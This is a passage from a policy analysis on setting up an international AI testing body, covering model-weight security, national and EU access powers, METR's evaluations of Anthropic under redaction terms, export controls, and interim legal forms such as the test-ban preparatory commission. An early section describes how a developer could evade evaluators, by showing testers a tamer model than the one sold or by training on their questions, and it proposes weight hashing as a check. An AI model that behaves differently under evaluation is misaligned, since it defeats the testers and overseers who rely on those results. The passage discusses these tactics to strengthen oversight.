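Neither precedent fully covers model weights. Someone who steals a chemical process still needs a plant, materials and skilled workers to use it, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Once copies spread, a country acting alone is unlikely to contain them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this argument about models that developers have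 released openly.

Test scores and methods are more like chemical secrets, since a leak would reduce the developer's lead without giving anyone the model. An AI body can therefore apply the chemical rules to test results, but it should avoid storing weights. It can test the model on the developer's own computers instead.

That creates two new problems. The developer could give the testers a tamer version of the model than the one it plans to sell. To prevent this, the developer can compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of them changes, while the testers watch. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an inspector can later use it to check whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. The developer could also record the testers' questions and train the model to pass them. The testers can forbid this by contract and save some questions for later,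 though they can't easily prove that a developer has kept its promise.

Any organization that holds confidential model information will attract thieves. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in the spring of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through an access point that staff had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A new international body would have the same problem, and more governments would be interested in its files.

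### What governments can already see

As of late 2026, national institutes get most of their access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major models before and after release. Britain's institute also relies on cooperation, so the White House could interrupt its access in September 2026 just by asking the companies to wait.

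A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether American agencies may share what they learn with foreign partners, and a founder should ask about this before designing a body that relies on those agencies for information.

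Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to supply documents and other information. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model through an API or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

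These powers are less useful to an international body than they look. The act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer has a good argument against handing over results for a model it hasn't released. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but it doesn't mention international organizations. If the EU joined a new AI body, EU lawmakers might have to amend the act before the Commission could share a developer's files with it.

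Three American states have laws that mainly produce public information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

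Anyone can read the published frameworks, so a scientific panel or a standards committee can use them without permission. The incident reports go to state officials. California also requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send summaries to its emergency office, which is closer to what a testing body wants. But none of the three laws gives an international body a right to see more than the public does. The Illinois audits may eventually help, if developers let auditors share their full findings with a foreign institute.

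### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows what a contract can achieve without a treaty or statute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR reported very little trouble with redactions.

A later review had less favorable terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but readers could not have known in advance that a critical review would appear.

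In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather let outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. By then, Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

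The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

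Anthropic's reason is plausible, since competitors could use a detailed account of how AI speeds up research, but it is hard for anyone else to check. METR said that much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. The arrangement still allowed public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

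An international body should insist on at least the November terms. It should be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval and to state how far they rest on redacted evidence. It could also improve on those terms. In METR's case the company decided what to redact, but a body with several members could have a small panel of cleared experts from different countries decide whether each disputed passage really contained a secret. A second team could read the full evidence and report whether it agreed with the first. Developers may resist both ideas because each would let more people learn their secrets.

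### Export controls

Export controls can prevent a developer from sharing information even when it wants to. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, so a developer may need a license before it briefs a testing team with mixed nationalities. It would rarely need one to share a test score alone, but it might need one to share details of how it trained its model, or model answers that explain how to build a weapon.

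According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. If an international body had been testing either model at the time, it would probably have lost access for almost three weeks, whatever its contract with Anthropic said, because a private contract can't override an export order.

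On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

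Under the draft, a testing body in Geneva could probably query an unreleased Chinese model through an API without a license, if the developer agreed, but it would probably need a license to install the model on its own servers. This is another reason to test on the developer's computers. It also means that research into a restricted model's internal workings would depend on Beijing's approval.

The best way to handle export rules is a treaty clause under which members license the body's whole staff for defined kinds of information and decide on anything else within, say, ten days. The alternative is to let only Americans test American models and only Chinese staff test Chinese ones, but each government would then have to trust its rival's citizens, which would defeat much of the purpose of an international body. A body without a treaty has to request licenses one government at a time, and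 should do so before signing a contract that promises results by a certain date.

### One request through four bodies

Consider a developer in California that has tested whether an unreleased model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. An international body wants the scores, the test method and fifty of the model's answers. Its legal form affects whom it has to ask and what happens if the answers leak:

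| Body | Legal basis | Who can refuse | Remedy for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization | The treaty and an American law that carries it out | The president, on national security grounds | A claim against the US government, if the law allows one |
| UN panel | None; the panel can only invite the developer to share | The developer's chief executive | Arbitration with the UN, if the contract provides for it |
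| Club hosted by the OECD | A contract between the developer and the OECD | The developer's chief executive or the OECD's Secretary-General | Arbitration with the OECD, if the contract provides for it |
| Network of institutes | The developer's agreement with the American institute | The American institute's director or the White House, and often the developer | Action under American law against an American leaker; much less against a foreign institute |

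The treaty organization's director sends the request to the American national authority, which orders the developer to comply. If the developer objects, officials go to court. This is the only one of the four routes that can overcome a developer's refusal. It works only if the United States has ratified the treaty and Congress has passed a law to carry it out. The example assumes that Congress copied the chemical weapons law, including the president's power to refuse a request and the company's right to compensation. Without American membership, the organization has to ask the developer for a contract.

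The UN's scientific panel has no power to demand confidential model information, so its co-chairs write to the developer to request it. The chief executive can decline without giving a reason. If the developer agrees, the UN Secretariat has to sign the confidentiality agreement because the panel isn't a legal person. The developer's lawyers will want an arbitration clause because the UN is immune from lawsuits. They may also point out that the panel exists to publish what it learns. The panel would do better to ask for a summary it can publish.

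A club at the OECD also needs the developer's consent, and the OECD, as host, must be willing to take responsibility for the secrets. The contract should state that member governments can't see the answers without permission, since their officials may otherwise assume they can read anything the secretariat holds. If an official leaks the answers anyway, the club can suspend her country, but the developer will probably have to seek compensation from the OECD.

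In the network, the British institute asks the American one for test results, which it may already have from its own testing. This could take only days. But the American institute's agreement with the developer may forbid sharing them, and the White House can stop the transfer even if the developer approves. An American official who reveals a trade secret without authorization commits a federal crime. If the information leaks in London, the developer has no claim under a non-binding memorandum, and the American institute's main sanction is to stop sharing.

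All four requests may also need an export license, most likely because of the fifty answers. The body can reduce that risk by asking first for the scores and the method, then reading the answers later on the developer's premises. It could then judge whether the test was sound without keeping anything in its own files that could help someone make the virus.

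## Starting before the final legal form is ready, and changing it later

Founders who want a treaty organization may wait years for ratifications, while AI developers release new models every few months. They can start sooner under a temporary arrangement and move to a permanent one later. There are five common ways to do this:

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What it can do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
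| Interim secretariat | A request to an existing organization, usually in a resolution | Draft rules, seek ratifications, negotiate agreements for later approval | The organization that employs the staff |
| Preparatory commission | A decision by the states that signed the treaty | Hire, buy and build, if the signatories gave it legal personality | The commission, under the signatories' direction |
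| Provisional council | A short separate agreement between the founders | Plan the organization, choose a site, spend a limited budget | The founding governments, unless the council has legal personality |
| Provisional application | A clause in the treaty or a side agreement | Put the treaty's duties into effect before ratification | Each state, for its own breaches |
| Temporary hosting | An agreement with the host | Whatever the host's own rules allow | The host, as employer and signer of contracts |

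Only provisional application binds states to a treaty's duties before it enters into force. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally stop applying the treaty this way by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to join. The International Energy Agency's founders used this method safely, but it can be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators held that provisional application had bound Russia anyway and ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

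### The nuclear test-ban commission

The nuclear test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its signatories created a preparatory commission by resolution on 19 November, so no parliament had to ratify anything first. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) gave the commission "standing as an international organization" and the authority to make agreements. Every signatory is a member and pays on a scale adapted from the UN's. A member more than a year late in paying loses its vote until it pays, unless the commission accepts that it couldn't pay. If members can't reach consensus on an important matter, they wait 24 hours and then decide by a two-thirds majority.

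Delegates to the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission suspended its first session on 22 November 1996 without agreeing on a budget, a structure or staff, Johnson reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (1996). But the secretariat opened in Vienna the following March, after the commission reached a host country agreement with Austria, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The commission is not part of the UN, though the two have had a relationship agreement since 2000.

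The commission now looks much like a permanent organization. In July 2025 it had 340 staff from 92 countries, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Its budget for that year was $139 million, and its total resources since 1997 came to about $3.15 billion. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that the commission had certified 293 of a planned 321 monitoring stations by the end of 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

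The treaty itself is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but eight of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The United States and China are among the eight, but both still take part in the commission's work. China hosts a monitoring station that the commission certified in 2025, and the United States has donated software for analyzing the data.

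The wait has caused problems. The commission can train inspectors and buy their equipment, but nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force. It also has to arrange immunities and customs exemptions with each country that hosts its stations, and only 42 of the 89 hosts have such agreements in force. Many stations need new equipment, but members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring.

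Founders of an AI testing body could use the same method to reduce the risk from a demanding entry-into-force clause. Suppose their treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China. If the signatories create a preparatory commission on the first day, it can test public models, sign contracts with willing developers and write confidentiality rules before the treaty enters into force. If one of the two countries never ratifies, the others still have a working testing body, although it can't compel anyone to cooperate.

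A useful commission may also weaken the incentive to ratify, because governments get its results without accepting the treaty's duties. This probably matters little for the test ban, since the countries that have not ratified it have military reasons not to. It could matter more for AI if a government wants test results but not inspectors. The commission could then give its most detailed reports only to states that have ratified.

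### CERN and the trade agreement of 1947

CERN needed its temporary form for less than three years. In February 1952, eleven European governments agreed to set up a provisional council, with eighteen months to draft a founding treaty and plan a laboratory. The council chose Geneva as the site that October and put groups of physicists to work on the design. The treaty was ready for signature in mid-1953, but ratification took longer than expected, so the governments extended the council's term. Construction began in May 1954, four months before the treaty entered into force.

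The provisional council ceased to exist when that happened, on 29 September, and the permanent council first met about a week later. In the meantime, the provisional council's secretary-general, the physicist Edoardo Amaldi, reportedly held the laboratory's assets on its behalf. The test-ban commission's founders avoided such a gap. The commission's assets, debts and functions will pass to the permanent organization at the first conference of the treaty's parties, and the commission will exist until that conference ends.

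The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade stayed provisional for much longer, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Governments negotiated it in 1947, expecting an International Trade Organization to take it over, and eight of them began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. But the US Congress never approved the organization's charter, and President Truman gave up on it in 1950. Members proposed a smaller Organization for Trade Cooperation in 1955, but Congress did not approve that either. The agreement's staff formally served the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization, which had been set up to prepare for that organization.

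Members still negotiated eight rounds of trade rules and tariff cuts under the provisional agreement. However, governments had agreed to apply much of it only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States could therefore put extra duties on subsidized imports for three decades without showing, as the agreement otherwise required, that the imports had harmed an American industry. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a state could rely on an older secrecy law to block access to model information for as long as the treaty stayed provisional.

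CERN's founders had an easier task, because a few friendly governments were paying for one project they all wanted. Their council also had a deadline, so they had to decide whether to continue.

### The Advisory Centre's interim secretariat

A small organization may need only a few people to prepare for its opening. For the Advisory Centre on investment disputes, delegates recommended that UNCITRAL's existing secretariat, a division of the UN's legal office, do this work. The task list that UNCITRAL circulated in May 2026 would suit most new organizations:

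- promote the founding treaty and, if states want one, organize a signing ceremony;
- help check whether the conditions for entry into force have been met;
- draft a host country agreement, a relationship agreement with the UN and agreements with donors, and begin negotiating them;
- draft the rules on immunities, staff, money and procedure;
- prepare the first budget, including what each member owes;
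- write the terms of reference for the director's job;
- help set up a trust fund for early contributions;
- convene the governing bodies' first meetings.

An AI testing body would add a standard contract for developers and rules on confidential model information.

The interim secretariat's authority would be limited. According to UNCITRAL's summary of the Paris meeting, the secretariat should not recruit the director or permanent staff, and should not represent the center without express permission.

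By May, the estimated annual cost of its three posts (a lawyer, a junior lawyer and an assistant) had risen from about $400,000 to $538,800. Travel, equipment, outside services and a 13 percent charge for UN support brought the total to $707,154. That total leaves out some help from other UN offices, which the charge may not fully cover.

Voluntary donations would have to fund all of this, and the work would begin only when the money arrived, in 2027 at the earliest under UNCITRAL's timetable. The plan calls for two trust funds. A UN fund would pay for the interim secretariat, and a second fund, which the host country might run, would collect money for the center's first operations. Donations meant for the center would therefore not be spent on years of preparation.

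The three employees would answer to the director of the UN division. Under the UNCITRAL secretariat's draft decision, the Secretary-General would also report on their work to UNCITRAL until the governing committee first met. If ratification stalled, UNCITRAL could recommend that the General Assembly end the arrangement. Delegates in Paris wanted this safeguard to stop the interim secretariat from continuing indefinitely, but they did not recommend an end date. At the May estimate, four years of preparation would cost $2.8 million, more than 60 percent of the center's planned annual budget.

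### Moving to a permanent form

Gavi, which helps poorer countries vaccinate children, changed both its legal form and its host. It began in 2000 as an alliance with no legal personality. UNICEF employed its secretariat in Geneva, while a separate American charity with its own board held much of the alliance's money. UNICEF also sat on the alliance's board and bought vaccines for it. In 2008 the two boards merged into one, under a Swiss foundation. The secretariat left UNICEF at the start of 2009, at the same time as the Global Fund left the World Health Organization. Switzerland recognized the foundation as an international institution with immunities that June. UNICEF kept its board seat and continued to buy the vaccines.

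The International Organization for Migration (IOM) had a much easier change to make. It began in 1951 as a provisional committee for moving migrants out of postwar Europe and got a permanent constitution three years later. By 2016 it had its own members, staff and budget, and wanted closer ties to the UN. Its council approved a relationship agreement on 30 June, the UN General Assembly approved it in July, and the two organizations signed it on 19 September. IOM became a related organization of the UN without creating a new legal person, so its employees kept the same employer and its contracts stayed valid.

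Joining the UN system also left the organization's immunities largely unchanged, still dependent on its agreements with individual countries, and gave it no new powers. The relationship agreement describes it as "non-normative", meaning that it does not set rules, and critics objected that the organization's constitution gave it no clear mandate to protect migrants' rights. Signing a relationship agreement with the UN would not fix an AI body's weak mandate either.

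A hosted AI testing body that became independent would have to make a change more like Gavi's:

| What moves | What the host and the new body must do | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | End the old contracts, offer new ones and settle pensions | Security clearances or export licenses may cover only the old employer |
| Contracts | Get the other party's consent, unless the contract allows a transfer | A developer may take the chance to reduce access |
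| Funds | Agree with donors on unspent money and close the accounts | Donors may ask for earmarked money back |
| Immunities | Sign new agreements before the host's protection ends | A private-law foundation has no automatic protection |
| Data | Hand over the files and delete spare copies | A confidentiality agreement may forbid the transfer |

The body should move its data last, because a company could ask a court for any test logs that leave the host's archives before the new body's immunities take effect. Founders can avoid much of the bargaining over contract transfers if every early contract allows the host to transfer it to a successor that accepts the same duties.

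### How long international organizations last

*Death of International Organizations* (2020), by the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, traced 561 intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) identified wars, crises and other outside shocks as a leading cause. Organizations that were new, had few members or lacked central structures were more likely to die.

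Some organizations survive but achieve little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray examined about seventy international economic organizations. She classified around 52 percent as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which still operated but made little progress toward their goals. Organizations did better when they could attract good staff and give them some autonomy.

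Both studies concern established organizations, so they don't show how often temporary ones fail. Still, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's results are a reason for founders to give an interim body a proper secretariat early. Gray's results suggest that offering only short contracts could be a mistake, and that a reviewer should ask what the body has achieved as well as whether it still meets.

### A clause to review the temporary form

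Starting early lets a body test models, train staff and show doubtful governments what it can do. The danger is that members get used to the temporary form and never give the body the powers or the reliable funding it needs. A fixed closing date would prevent this, but it could also destroy a useful body because a few legislatures were slow. Founders could instead set a date by which the signatories have to choose:

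> 1. The Interim Body shall operate for three years from the day this Agreement opens for signature. A majority of the signatories voting may extend this period twice, by up to two years each time.
> 2. At least six months before each vote, a reviewer who has never worked for the Interim Body shall publish a report on its results, its costs and the obstacles to entry into force.
> 3. Before the second extension ends, the signatories shall decide whether to propose easier conditions for entry into force, give the Interim Body a different permanent form, or close it. If they do not decide, the Interim Body shall accept no new work and shall close within twelve months.
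> 4. The Interim Body's assets, debts, contracts and records shall pass to its successor. Confidential model information shall pass only if the developer consents and the successor can protect it equally well.

Under this clause the body could work for up to seven years before it had to start closing. Extensions need only a simple majority because a higher threshold would make it too easy to close the body. With all thirty signatories voting, a two-thirds rule would let eleven of them block an extension, while blocking one under a simple majority would take fifteen.

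The third paragraph is the most likely to fail. States that have already ratified would have to consent to easier conditions for entry into force, and governments that like the temporary arrangement might amend the clause to allow more extensions. The test-ban commission's members would probably have done so, with good reason, since closing the commission would have shut down a working monitoring network. But they would have had to review an independent account of the costs and vote in public on whether to keep waiting for the same 44 ratifications.
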